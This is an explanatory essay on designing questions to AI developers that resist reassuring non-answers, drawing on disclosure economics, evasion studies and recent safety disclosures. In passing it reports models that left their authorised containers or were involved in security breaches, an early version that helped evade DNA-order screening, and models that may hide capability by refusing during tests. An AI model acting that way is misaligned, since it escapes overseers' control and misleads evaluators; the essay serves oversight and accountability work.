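# Designing questions to AI developers that cannot be answered with reassurance

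## Who asks AI developers about safety, and in what form the answers come

Companies that build AI systems know far more about them than anyone outside. They hold the training data, the internal test results and the logs of what went wrong, and outsiders learn about most of this by asking or by reading what the companies choose to publish. Here, "developer" means either a company that trains a model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or a vendor that sells a product built on one. A vendor that licenses its model from another company may know little more about it than the vendor's customers do.

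Suppose someone asks a developer whether anybody outside the company tested its new model for help with biological weapons, and what came of it. Here is an invented answer:

> We take biological risk extremely seriously. Leading independent experts test our models before release, and we work continuously to strengthen our safeguards.

And here is an answer that OpenAI could give about its model GPT-6.2 Astra, pieced together from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the work of an independent evaluator of biological risks:

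> SecureBio got access on 26 October 2026. One of its tests measures whether a model will help someone evade the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. With our separate biological filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of those requests. After SecureBio reported this, we supplied an updated version, which refused all of them. The public release followed on 17 November.

The first answer is *reassurance*, meaning that a developer with poor safety practices could give it as easily as one with good practices. It may well be true, but the asker has no way to tell. The second makes *falsifiable claims*, statements specific enough that some named observation or document would expose them if they were false. SecureBio's interim findings of 30 October could serve as that check, as could a rerun of the same test on the same early version. A falsifiable claim can be unflattering,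 as the 2.1% is, and it can also be a lie, though somebody could discover that.

An answer is *decision-relevant* if it can change what the asker does, which depends on who is asking. SecureBio points out that OpenAI's filters can be off for customers with trusted access. A laboratory applying for that access would have had good reason to turn down the early version, but a city buying the ordinary product would not, because every version with the full production safeguards refused the requests throughout.

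### Buyers, auditors and regulators

A buyer is a company, hospital or public agency choosing a product. It can buy, refuse, or buy with restrictions, for instance by barring certain uses or writing the vendor's promises into the contract. Its leverage is the sale, which is strongest before it signs. A small town may have little leverage over a large vendor, so public bodies sometimes buy together, which can raise their bargaining power. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, reports that in one dataset more than four in five US state AI contracts went through a single cooperative purchasing platform. Joint buying also makes the first contract unusually important, because its boilerplate tends to become the template for every state that joins later.

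An auditor examines a developer's claims and gives an opinion on which other people rely. Third-party evaluators are outside organisations, such as SecureBio, that test a developer's models or review its safety claims, and they do much the same job. The auditor has to decide whether to endorse a claim, qualify it, or decline to endorse it. It has leverage because it can see material that a buyer never will, and it can withhold its endorsement if it is not shown enough. But the developer usually grants that access and often hires the auditor. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the US government to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

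A regulator decides whether to investigate, fine, order a change or, in some jurisdictions, keep a product off the market. A legal penalty backs its questions, at least where a statute provides one. Legislators also ask questions, but an individual legislator may have only publicity to back them up.

### The formats

Buyers mostly ask through a procurement questionnaire, a standard list of questions that a vendor answers before or during a purchase. One American example is the *FactSheet for AI Systems* from the GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of 23 open-ended questions used by more than 300 public-sector organisations. Some questions ask for specifics, such as the vendor's current performance on its own metrics, or whether the vendor or an independent party has studied the system's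 bias or accuracy and, if so, whether the agency can read the study. Others assume a favourable answer, such as "How is bias managed effectively?" The vendor writes the answers and agency staff read them. According to Kuehnert and colleagues, the coalition mainly checks whether the sheet is complete, so each government has to judge the quality of the answers itself. Virginia ODGA's *AI Vendor Assessment Plan*, from the state's data governance office, ties its questionnaire more closely to the purchase by using the answers to inform what the state requires in the contract.

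The model card is older and began as a proposal from researchers, mostly at Google. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) were responding to errors that came to light only after products were in use. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. They proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages, in a standard form so that readers could compare models. A card would give the model's maker, date and version, its intended and unsuitable uses, the data behind the tests, and the results. Above all, it would break the results down by group and by combinations of groups, so that a good average could not hide a high error rate for darker-skinned women. The developer writes the card for almost anyone who might use the model or be affected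 by it, and nobody has to check it before publication. Mitchell and colleagues also accepted that a card might have to leave out details of the training data, and they did not want to force companies to reveal proprietary techniques. Developers have since filled in their cards with very different amounts of detail.

A model card describes a model by itself, but people mostly use models inside larger products. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, defines a system card as a disclosure about how a whole AI system, often several models working together, performs a task. NTIA cites Meta's 2022 explanation that systems need a separate document because the same image classifier can help one system flag harmful posts and another recommend posts people might like, and a card about the classifier covers neither system. At the large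 laboratories, the system card has since become the main safety document released with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is well over seventy pages long, with chapters on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), false statements, deceptive behaviour and dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day it released that model.

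Outside testers sometimes contribute. The GPT-6 Astra card has sections on particular tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, a private evaluator. The rest of the card is the developer's own account.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy, covering all its models, on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and how it will respond if it finds them. The point at which the developer says it must respond is called a *threshold*. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July 2026, one threshold is the ability to give significant help with chemical or biological weapons to people who have only a basic technical background. The readers include staff, policymakers and rival developers. Anthropic writes the policy and can change it with the approval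 of its own board, in consultation with a trust that has a role in the company's governance. The July text was the ninth version. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures, but not of whether the results were safe.

The newest of these documents is the risk report, in which a developer argues that the present risk from its models is at a stated level. Anthropic tried out the form in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the danger of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. It was published with two reviews, one internal and one by METR, an independent evaluator. The conclusion of such a report can be stated in a few words, and the developer can revise it. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger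 "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company raised its risk estimate for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

Under its July 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its own experts draft the report, and the chief executive and one other officer approve it. Outside review is compulsory only when the report covers models above a high capability threshold and the public version omits too much for a reader to meaningfully assess the conclusions. People inside the company's governance decide whether both conditions hold, although the trust can also request a review itself. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research centre GovAI (unrelated to the coalition of local governments with the same name), welcomes the reports but notes that they still rest largely on self-reporting.

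A request for information is a formal demand for documents or answers, which may or may not carry a penalty. The authority picks the questions and the developer writes the reply, presumably with its lawyers' help. The authority can check the reply only against whatever evidence it can get. In August 2026 the US congressman Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic about several incidents in which its models had been involved in security breaches. Anthropic replied two weeks later. Casar (2026) wrote back on 2 September with a list of what was missing, including how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container (the closed environment meant to confine it). A reply that leaves out the information asked for is a *non-answer*, whether the developer refuses openly or changes the subject. Anthropic did give an assurance that its production safeguards would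 have prevented the behaviour, but Casar objected that nobody outside the company could evaluate this while it withheld the logs. His letter set a deadline of 15 September and mentioned no penalty for missing it.

### One document, many readers

Most of these documents have more readers than they can serve. Mitchell and colleagues listed seven groups who might use a card of one or two pages, from machine-learning engineers to policymakers to people the model affects. Six years later, NTIA summarised public comments and recorded no agreement on who such documents were for. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had prospective users in mind. Mozilla thought cards could give regulators a starting point for investigations, and the US Chamber of Commerce wanted the average person to understand them. Writing about company reporting in general, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) likewise argue in *AI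 Transparency Starts With the Audience* that a single report will not satisfy every reader, because investors want to know about a company's financial position, governments about effects on society, and researchers about whatever helps them make AI safer.

The 2.1% from SecureBio's test shows why this pushes a writer towards safe generalities. A safety researcher needs the number. A customer may think it describes the product on sale, which refused all of those requests. A rival's sales team can quote it, a lawyer will worry about its use in a lawsuit, and a security officer may worry that it tells attackers which layer of defence was weak. Everyone but the researcher gives the company a reason to soften or cut the number. The company can end up with "We tested our safeguards with outside experts and improved them", which avoids all these objections, without anyone intending to mislead.

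A developer can instead publish nearly everything, as the longest system cards come close to doing. This suits researchers but is too much for buyers. NTIA likened idiosyncratic technical documents to dense privacy notices, which put a heavy burden on the people they are supposed to inform.

Giving different audiences different versions helps with both problems. NTIA suggested giving some information to government in confidence and offering the rest at several levels of depth. Anthropic does something like this with its risk reports. At least 200 employees receive the full text, outside reviewers receive it with only legally necessary cuts, and the public gets a version that marks each redaction. The public therefore has to trust the reviewers about the parts it cannot see.

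A procurement questionnaire should be the easiest way to get useful answers, since the vendor is answering one agency about one purchase. The GovAI Coalition gave up part of that advantage by keeping a public registry of the FactSheets that vendors complete. A vendor who knows that competitors and future customers will read the sheet has to write for them too. Kuehnert and colleagues describe the FactSheet as at once a showcase for the vendor, a tool for due diligence and a way to start a conversation.

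## Testing a question before sending it: would a careless developer answer differently?

Before sending a question, an asker can imagine two developers, one with adequate safeguards and one without, and write down what each would probably reply. If the replies look alike, the answers will be reassuring whichever developer gives them, even if both are honest. "Do you take safety seriously?" fails this test because both would probably say yes. "Do you red-team your product?" (that is, attack it yourself to find its weaknesses) also fails, though it sounds tougher, because a vendor whose staff spent one afternoon on it can truthfully say yes.

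Most real questions fall somewhere between useless and decisive, so it helps to put probabilities on the replies.

### Likelihood ratios

Call the developer's safeguards adequate (A) or inadequate (I), and let r be its reply. The asker starts with some estimate of the chance that the safeguards are inadequate, P(I), which statisticians call the prior. Bayes' rule gives the chance after the reply, with the vertical bar meaning "given":

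P(I | r) = P(r | I) × P(I) / [P(r | I) × P(I) + P(r | A) × P(A)]

The rule is easier to use in terms of odds:

odds of I after the reply = odds of I before the reply × P(r | I) / P(r | A)

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how often inadequate developers give this reply divided by how often adequate ones do. A ratio of 4 multiplies the odds of inadequacy by four. Reassurance is a reply with a ratio close to 1, so it barely changes those odds.

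In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the economist Paul Milgrom calls a signal with a ratio of exactly 1 "neutral". He also proves that a signal with a more favourable ratio than another is better news whatever the recipient's prior, unless the recipient was already certain. Two members of a purchasing committee can therefore disagree about a vendor and still agree on which reply would be more encouraging.

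The probabilities will usually be guesses, but rough guesses are often good enough because the difference between a bad question and a decent one tends to be large.

### An invented purchase

Suppose a hospital is considering buying an AI assistant and puts the chance that its safeguards are inadequate at 20%. An adequate product would gain the hospital 30, an inadequate one would cost it 100, and not buying is worth 0. These numbers are invented, and the amounts could be in thousands of dollars. If the hospital buys without asking anything, its expected gain is 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 4. Buying makes sense as long as the chance of inadequate safeguards is below 30/130, or about 23%.

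The hospital could ask a general question, such as whether the vendor tests its product thoroughly for safety. Suppose 99% of adequate developers and 97% of inadequate ones give the reassuring answer. Or it could demand a report of an outside test on the released version. Suppose 80% of adequate developers can supply one and only 20% of inadequate ones can. (Some adequate developers fail because their test is unfinished, or because a contract stops them from sharing it.)

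| What the hospital asks | Reply | Share of developers | Risk after the reply | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General question | Reassuring | 98.6% | 19.7% | Buy |
| General question | Anything else | 1.4% | 42.9% | Refuse |
| Demand for a test report | Supplied | 68% | 5.9% | Buy |
| Demand for a test report | Not supplied | 32% | 50% | Refuse |

A question's value is how much the hospital's expected result improves when it can act on the reply. If the hospital asks the general question, buys from every developer that reassures it and refuses the rest, its expected result is 0.792 × 30 − 0.194 × 100 = 4.36. That is 0.36 more than if it had asked nothing, and the whole gain comes from refusing the 1.4% of developers that failed to give the obvious reassurance. Demanding a report raises the expected result to 0.64 × 30 − 0.04 × 100 = 15.2, a gain of 11.2. Knowing the truth about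 every developer would add 20.

The demand turns away some good developers. Of the 32 in every 100 that supply no report, 16 have adequate safeguards. The hospital accepts losing what it would have gained from them because its losses from the other 16 would have been far larger.

A question can also be informative without affecting a decision. If the hospital had started with a risk of 5%, a missing report would have raised it only to about 17%. That is still below the 23% cut-off, so the hospital would have bought the product with or without the report. A regulator facing a larger loss from the same product might have a much lower cut-off, so the same reply could change its decision.

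The ratio can also get worse over time. Once vendors learn that hospitals want outside reports, some careless ones will find a lenient tester. If 60% of inadequate developers could produce a passable report, asking for one would add only 3.2. It would still work better than the general question, but the hospital would have good reason to start asking who the tester was and what it had access to.

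### Why costless statements carry so little

The general question fails because a developer can answer it without effort or expense, whatever the truth is. Economists call such messages *cheap talk*. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much these messages can convey when the sender knows more than the receiver and the two want somewhat different things.

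The worst case is close to an ordinary sale, in which the buyer either buys or doesn't, and the seller wants the sale whatever the quality of its product. If some sentence made buyers more willing to buy, every seller would use it, including those with bad products, so buyers would learn nothing from it and stop responding to it. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, lists this among the situations in which no equilibrium is informative. (An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which neither side can do better by changing only its own part.) Every cheap-talk game has at least a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the sender's words have no connection to the facts and the receiver sensibly ignores them.

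When interests partly coincide, only coarse information gets through. Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The buyer wants to rely on the product exactly as much as its quality deserves, and the vendor wants the buyer to rely on it 10 points more than that. Exact figures are not believable, because every vendor would overstate them. But Wolitzky's formulas imply that the vendor can credibly say whether the quality is below or above 30. A buyer who hears "below" will assume the midpoint, 15, and one who hears "above" will assume 65. A vendor whose product is at exactly 30 wants the buyer to assume 40, which is 25 points from both 15 and 65, so it has no preference between the two messages. Vendors below 30 prefer to admit it, because a buyer who assumed 65 would rely on the product more than even they want. With a 10-point gap between what the two sides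 want, no more detailed message is believable, and once the gap reaches 25 points, the vendor cannot credibly say anything about quality.

The low band is also narrower than the high one, which fits the common-sense rule that admissions deserve more trust than boasts. A vendor that tells a hospital not to use its assistant for triage gives up some business that it could have kept by calling the assistant suitable for all clinical settings. It may do so because it fears the complaints and lawsuits that such use would bring.

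Wolitzky describes another exception, from a model by Chakraborty and Harbaugh. A seller has two products and earns the same from either, and the buyer will take at most one. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and in the example a truthful comparison raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. So "Which of your two models is less likely to give unsafe dosing advice?" may get a more useful answer than "Are your models safe?" Wolitzky doubts that the result is robust, though. If the vendor earned slightly more on one model, it would probably recommend that one.

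Sellers can go beyond cheap talk by making statements that would harm them if false. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and verifiable disclosure, where the sender can withhold information but cannot lie, at the other. Legal penalties for false answers and evidence that others can check both move a statement towards the verifiable end.

### Why silence should be bad news

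At the verifiable end, theory gives a strong result that economists call *unravelling*. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains it with a box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may stay silent or be vague, but cannot lie. If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. A seller who says nothing presumably has an empty box.

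The same reasoning applies to a safety test with scores from 0 to 100, where higher is better and developers can withhold their scores but cannot fake them:

1. Suppose every developer stays silent. Buyers assume the average, 50.
2. Any developer with more than 50 now gains by publishing its score, so it does.
3. The developers still silent have scores between 0 and 50, with an average of 25. Buyers lower their estimate to 25.
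4. Developers with more than 25 publish, and the average among the silent falls to 12.5.
5. This continues until only a developer with the lowest possible score has nothing to gain by publishing.

Grossman was mainly interested in monopolists, because buyers know least about new products and new products often have only one seller. In his argument, the buyer only has to ask why a firm with a good result would have withheld it, so no rival is needed to expose the silent firm. That matters for frontier AI, where a buyer may have few other suppliers to compare.

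Milgrom reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can report or conceal each of them. In equilibrium the buyer assumes the worst about anything withheld, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything relevant. Milgrom then supposes that the buyer can take in only some of the data, in which case the salesman picks the most favourable items. A sceptical buyer who knows how many results there are can still assume that each hidden one is no better than the worst one shown. Three good scores should therefore impress a buyer much less if there were twenty tests than if there were only three.

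The argument depends on many assumptions. The developer must know its result, and the buyer must know that the developer has it. The buyer must be able to verify what the developer discloses, and disclosure must cost the developer almost nothing. Buyers must also agree on which results are better and treat a missing result as a bad one.

Grossman points out that a third party cannot check a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world," because it is unclear what "best" means. For such cases, he proposes a warranty against something both sides can observe later, such as a breakdown or a lost lawsuit. A confident lawyer can charge $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss without having to explain every past case. In Grossman's model, buyers treat anything less than a full warranty as they would silence. However, he assumes that the customer cannot affect the chance of failure, whereas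 a hospital can affect it by deploying an AI assistant carelessly.

### When nobody knows whether the evidence exists

Sellers often stay silent anyway. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a research review, treats the reason as one of three key theoretical issues in the field. One influential explanation comes from *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985). If some sellers do not know their own quality, low-quality sellers can hide among them, as *Certification Design with Common Values* summarises Dye's result.

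In an invented example, three in four developers have run the safety test and know their scores, which are again equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. The rest have never run it, and outsiders cannot tell which developers have, so a silent developer may have no score to report. Unravelling now stops at a score of about 33. A quarter of all developers are silent because they never ran the test, and their true scores average 50. Another quarter are silent because they scored below 33, with an average of about 17. Buyers therefore assume a silent developer would score about 33, so developers who scored lower are better off keeping quiet.

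The range of results a developer can hide shrinks as outsiders become surer that the evidence exists. If 24 developers in 25 had run the test, the cut-off would fall to about 17. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, a later paper by Dye, models investors who sometimes find out whether a firm has received information. The more likely they are to find out, the lower the cut-off below which the firm withholds it.

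The first question should be whether the test was run, on which version and when, and only then should the asker request the result. A developer that says yes can no longer claim not to know its score. If it says no, a test log, a contractor's invoice or a former employee could contradict it. Refusing to say whether the test was run is a worse sign than an honest no in this example, since developers that never ran it have no reason to refuse.

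If a developer honestly answers that it has not run a test, that answer should have consequences too. Otherwise, a developer that suspects a bad result does best not to run the test. Porat (2017) and a co-author study a related problem in contract law, where disclosure rules affect whether an owner investigates an asset before selling it. They find that mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best outcome when owners already know more than buyers before investigating, and that a voluntary rule is more efficient under certain conditions. An AI buyer can avoid much of this problem by requiring developers to run the test as well as disclose the result. In the model in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017), sellers disclose less often when the damages for withholding information go up, so fines for withholding are less dependable than they look.

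### People who trust silence too much

Unravelling also fails if readers do not draw the sceptical conclusion. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) used a laboratory game to test whether they do. A sender privately saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a receiver, but could not misreport it. The receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more for a closer guess, and the sender earned more for a higher one.

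If everyone reasoned as Grossman's buyers do, a receiver who was shown no number would guess 1, and every sender with a 2 or more would show it. If receivers instead treated a hidden number as a random draw, they would guess 3, and senders with a 1 or a 2 would do better by hiding theirs.

The senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, but many receivers were not sceptical enough when a number was withheld. Their guesses matched the beliefs they stated, so they seem to have misjudged what senders were hiding rather than guessed carelessly. How much senders withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to do, and on average those expectations were accurate.

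The receivers made this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback, and most buyers of AI don't get such feedback either. A hospital might buy an assistant once in several years and may never learn what was in a test report the vendor did not send. An auditor who sees many developers has a better chance of learning from mistakes. But the game used five numbers and had no sales team, so it is better evidence that the mistake is common than of how large it will be in a real purchase.

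In the invented purchase, the mistake would make the better question worthless. A hospital that demands the test report but buys whether or not it arrives has an expected gain of 4, the same as if it had never asked. If the report doesn't arrive, buying has an expected loss of 35.

### Do the conditions hold for AI developers?

A company that trains a model knows the results of the tests it ran. A vendor that licenses the model may not, in which case its silence is weak evidence about the model, though it does suggest that the vendor never asked its supplier. Outsiders are less likely to know what evidence exists, because a system card describes only the tests its developer chose to include, and readers usually cannot see which others it ran. An outside evaluator can fix this for a particular test by publishing its own account. After SecureBio published its account of testing GPT-6.2 Astra,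 including the date it got access, readers could tell that silence about that test did not mean it had never been run. Many tests have no such public record, so Dye's problem probably applies in most cases.

A buyer can check a disclosure only in part. Rerunning SecureBio's test on the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, would require access that OpenAI controls. Grossman had in mind facts that any third party can establish cheaply, like the weight of a diamond. A buyer can get closer to that by asking for a document written by an outsider it can contact.

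Disclosure usually carries some risk. Dye calls information proprietary if releasing it could change a firm's future earnings. A description of a training method would often qualify, and releasing a working jailbreak could also help attackers. The date of a test and the name of the tester usually would not qualify, so refusing to give them is harder to excuse. For more sensitive material, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes graded levels of disclosure. At one level, researchers share prompts or test records with vetted outsiders under agreed terms. At another, they say that they are withholding something and why, then release it once the risk has fallen.

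Offering a confidential channel also makes a refusal stronger evidence that a developer is inadequate. Suppose the channel let 95% of adequate developers supply the hospital's report instead of 80%, and made no difference to inadequate ones. A missing report would then mean an 80% risk that the developer is inadequate, instead of 50%, and the demand would add 14.8 instead of 11.2. Asking for less detail can help in a similar way. *Coarse Grades* finds that a certifier can attract more participants by publishing only a pass or a fail, because mediocre participants then share a grade with better ones. In its model, the information gained from wider participation outweighs the detail lost.

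Buyers of AI do not all agree on what a good result is. A high refusal rate may please a regulator but annoy a laboratory whose legitimate work keeps triggering the filters. Hotz, an economist at Duke University, and a co-author show that when products differ in several ways and buyers want different things, even a firm with a high-quality product may not disclose its quality when disclosure costs nothing, because more information can make buyers more willing to switch, which sets off a price war. An asker can reduce the ambiguity by saying which result it would consider good for its own use.

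Good developers may also keep quiet for fear of looking too eager. Theodore To and a co-author (2005) argue that, among senders with good news, the weakest have the most reason to announce it, so announcing it can make a sender look bad. They tested this by examining when academics use titles such as "Dr" in voicemail greetings and course syllabi. Requiring disclosure removes the embarrassment, so a gap in a document that a developer published unprompted is weaker evidence of a problem than a refusal to answer a direct question.

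How the asker handles the answers may be the least reliable part of the process. A vendor can fill in a GovAI Coalition FactSheet with non-answers, so the agencies that read it have to notice what is missing and be willing to reject the product because of it. An agency with no other supplier may not be able to refuse, but if a test report is missing, it can still keep the product out of high-stakes work until the report arrives.

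## Wording a question so that an evasive answer shows

People easily overlook a missing answer, even when they have just heard the question. Rogers and Norton, in *The Artful Dodger*, showed 333 people a four-minute mock political debate in which the second speaker gave the same answer, about universal health care, in every version. Some viewers heard the moderator ask him about health care, and others heard a question about illegal drugs. Afterwards, all of them had to pick the topic of the moderator's question from a list of four.

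Among viewers with no special instructions, 88% correctly picked the question the speaker had been asked when he had answered it, but only 39% did when he had dodged it. Viewers who were concentrating on whether they liked the speakers remembered a dodged question 25% of the time, the same rate as guessing. Viewers who were watching for dodges remembered it 69% of the time.

The dodge worked because drugs and health care are closely related. When the moderator asked about the War on Terror instead, more listeners noticed the dodge. Listeners also preferred a speaker who answered a similar question smoothly to one who answered the right question haltingly. A company's policy staff can usually write smoothly about a related subject.

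These percentages probably overstate the problem for written replies, because a buyer can reread a letter. Rogers and Norton also gave 48 other people only the text of the speaker's answer, and 94% could tell which question it fitted. An asker can test a reply in a similar way by covering the question, reading the reply, writing down the question it would answer, and comparing the two. Keeping the question in view also helps. In Harvard Magazine's *Todd Rogers studies how people dodge questions without being detected* (2012), Rogers said that when his team put the question's text on the screen, "everybody detected what was going on". Public bodies can keep the question in readers' view by publishing both sides of a correspondence. Hillier (2025), chair of the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee, told Anthropic in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* that she would publish the committee's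 letter and the reply.

### How much evasion to expect

The psychologist Peter Bull, who began this work with Kate Mayer, counts a response as a reply only if it gives the information the question requested. In 33 televised interviews with four British party leaders, Bull found that the politicians replied to 46% of questions on average. In *Can't answer?*, Bull and Strawson examined 23 sessions of Prime Minister's Questions and found that Theresa May replied to only 11% of the questions from Jeremy Corbyn, the leader of the opposition.

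Company executives look far more forthcoming. *Non-answers during conference calls* (Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina, 2019) used software to analyze about two million questions and answers from calls between managers and financial analysts. The software flagged about 11% of the answers as non-answers. But it searches for phrases such as "we do not disclose those numbers", so it mostly finds managers who admit that they are not answering. In a test on 500 answers, it also missed 21% of the real non-answers, and about four in ten of the answers it flagged were false alarms.

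Theresa May rarely admitted that she was evading a question. She ignored questions, changed them, or implied that she had already answered, which Bull's colleagues call covert evasion. Bott's article on the categories of evasion describes one added because of May, the non-specific response to a specific question. Such a response seems relevant but leaves out the detail requested. Much of what AI developers write to legislators fits that description. Bull writes in *The analysis of political equivocation by British political leaders* that his list has grown to 43 techniques.

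Open refusals are more useful to an asker than evasive answers because they are easier to punish. Wöbbeking's *Analysis of earnings calls* reports on a study of 1.2 million answers, which found that a company's share price falls shortly after its managers dodge questions or give muddled answers. The listeners on these calls are professionals with money at stake. A good question cannot force a developer to answer, but it can make it hard to withhold the information without being noticed.

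### Eight ways of not answering

Suppose a hospital asks a vendor how often its assistant gives dangerous advice about drug doses. The replies below are invented, and each could be true.

| Reply | What the vendor gives instead | Clause that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| "Doctors review its answers every week." | A process instead of a result | What did the latest review find? |
| "Our policy forbids unsafe dosing advice." | A policy instead of its record | When did the assistant last break the policy, and how often in the past 90 days? |
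| "Version 3 passed every dosing test." | An answer about another version | Answer for version 4.1, as supplied on 1 December. |
| "We track a clinical harm rate." | A metric without a number | What was the rate, and what limit did you set before testing? |
| "We found only 12 dangerous answers." | A number without a denominator | Out of how many, and how did you choose them? |
| "Please see our trust centre." | A link | Attach the document and give the page. |
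| "We are building a new dosing check." | An intention | Describe only what was running on 1 December. |
| "Our test results are confidential." | A plea of secrecy | Does a result exist, from what date, and how could we read it in confidence? |

Real replies tend to mix specific details with omissions. In December 2024, Park (2024), OpenAI's head of policy for the US and Canada, replied to senators who had written about intimate images made or shared without consent. The counts in his letter were for a related subject, child sexual abuse material: 3,252 pieces of content and 947 reports to the national centre for missing children in the first half of 2024. Park did not say how many uploads OpenAI had scanned or how many cases it thought it had missed, so a higher count could mean better detection or more abuse. He also wrote that specialist testers were trying to make sexual deepfakes with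 the video generator Sora, but did not say whether they had succeeded.

Park made at least one claim that an outsider with access could check. He said OpenAI ran a particular filter on all image uploads except those from customers who had met strict conditions for an exemption. The obvious follow-up question is how many customers were exempt.

A question should also ask what a denominator covers. When Anthropic replied to Congressman Casar in August 2026, it told him that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs for cases like the three security incidents it had disclosed. Casar objected that the company had not given the period, models or types of test the figure covered. Anthropic has since explained that its search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, so the figure was not the complete count of risky runs it had appeared to be. The company came across those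 transcripts while collecting material for METR, the independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

A question about a test score should also cover who ran the test and how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's full ability, an effort called *elicitation*. Without elicitation, a low score means little. If a developer reports that its model failed to plan a cyberattack, the asker needs to know what tools the model had, how many attempts it got, and whether its safeguards were off, because a model that refuses to try may still be able to do it. The pass mark should be dated before the test, because a developer that sees the score first can set the mark so that the model just passes.

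Where possible, the asker should request a specific document instead of a description. In an August letter to OpenAI, state attorneys general (2026) quoted a description of tests that prompt models "to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths" and demanded all materials relating to them. A company that has used such a phrase in public will struggle to claim that it doesn't understand the question. But "all materials" is very broad, and a buyer will usually do better to ask for one named report.

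An unfavorable answer is less awkward to give when it is listed as a multiple-choice option. The Future of Life Institute (2025) let developers select the answer that outside tests had finished only after broad internal deployment, and OpenAI chose it. "Not measured" should always be an option, because a developer with no figure will otherwise describe its process.

Finally, a named officer should sign the reply, rather than "the safety team." Signing gives the officer a reason to check the figures first and gives the questioner someone to call back.

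### Eight questions rewritten

The rewrites below assume a cover note that specifies the period and the model version. In the note, the questioner also tells the developer to write "not measured" or "withheld", with a reason, where that is true, and asks a named officer to sign. A vendor that licenses its model may have to write "our supplier has not told us" several times, and those answers are also useful.

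A developer can truthfully answer yes to the usual question, "Do you have safeguards against misuse?", even if its safeguards cover most traffic but not all of it. Anthropic could have done so for the eleven months after May 2025, when it first released models with filters against biological weapons. The filters did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

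> Which users or kinds of traffic does your filter for biological and chemical weapons not cover? How many conversations did it not check in the past twelve months, out of how many in total? In your latest test with the filter on, how many harmful requests got through, out of how many, and who wrote the requests?

A developer can answer yes to "Do independent experts test your models before release?" after a single brief test. Even if a government institute ran the tests, the asker should put the question to the developer, because the government may decline to answer. In January 2026, a member of the UK Parliament asked which companies had given the country's AI Security Institute early access to their latest models. The minister replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on such tests (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

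> Name each outside organisation that tested this version. When did each organisation's access begin and end, and when did you first use the model widely inside the company? Could each organisation test with the safeguards off, and could it publish without your approval? Attach each organisation's report. If nobody outside the company tested this version, write "none".

"Have you had any serious safety incidents?" lets the developer decide what counts as serious. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI for a list of all its incidents, a request that a developer cannot satisfy by discussing only the one already in the news. Such a request still needs a definition of "incident". The definition here adapts one from Casar's letters and adds the lesson of Anthropic's missing transcripts.

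> In the past twelve months, how many times did a model leave its test environment, use credentials you had not issued to it, or switch off monitoring? For each case, give the date, the model, how you found out, and when you told those affected. What share of your records did you search, how did you search them, and which records did you leave out?

Developers use new models for their own work before selling them. If asked "Do you apply the same standards internally?", they will rarely say no.

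> List each unreleased model that staff or automated agents used for real work in the past six months. For each, give the date of first use, the date you finished testing for dangerous capabilities, and every safeguard your public models have that it lacked. Which systems could each model reach that would let it alter the training or testing of a later model?

Vendors and buyers can mean different things by "the model" in the question "Have you tested the model we are buying?", because a model can change after testing and keep its name. The early version of GPT-6.2 Astra that did badly on SecureBio's test had the same product name as the update that did well.

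> Give the identifier and date of the version used in each test you cite, and of the version you would supply to us. List every change between them, including changes to filters, built-in instructions and tools. Which tests did you repeat after the last change, and what were the results before and after it?

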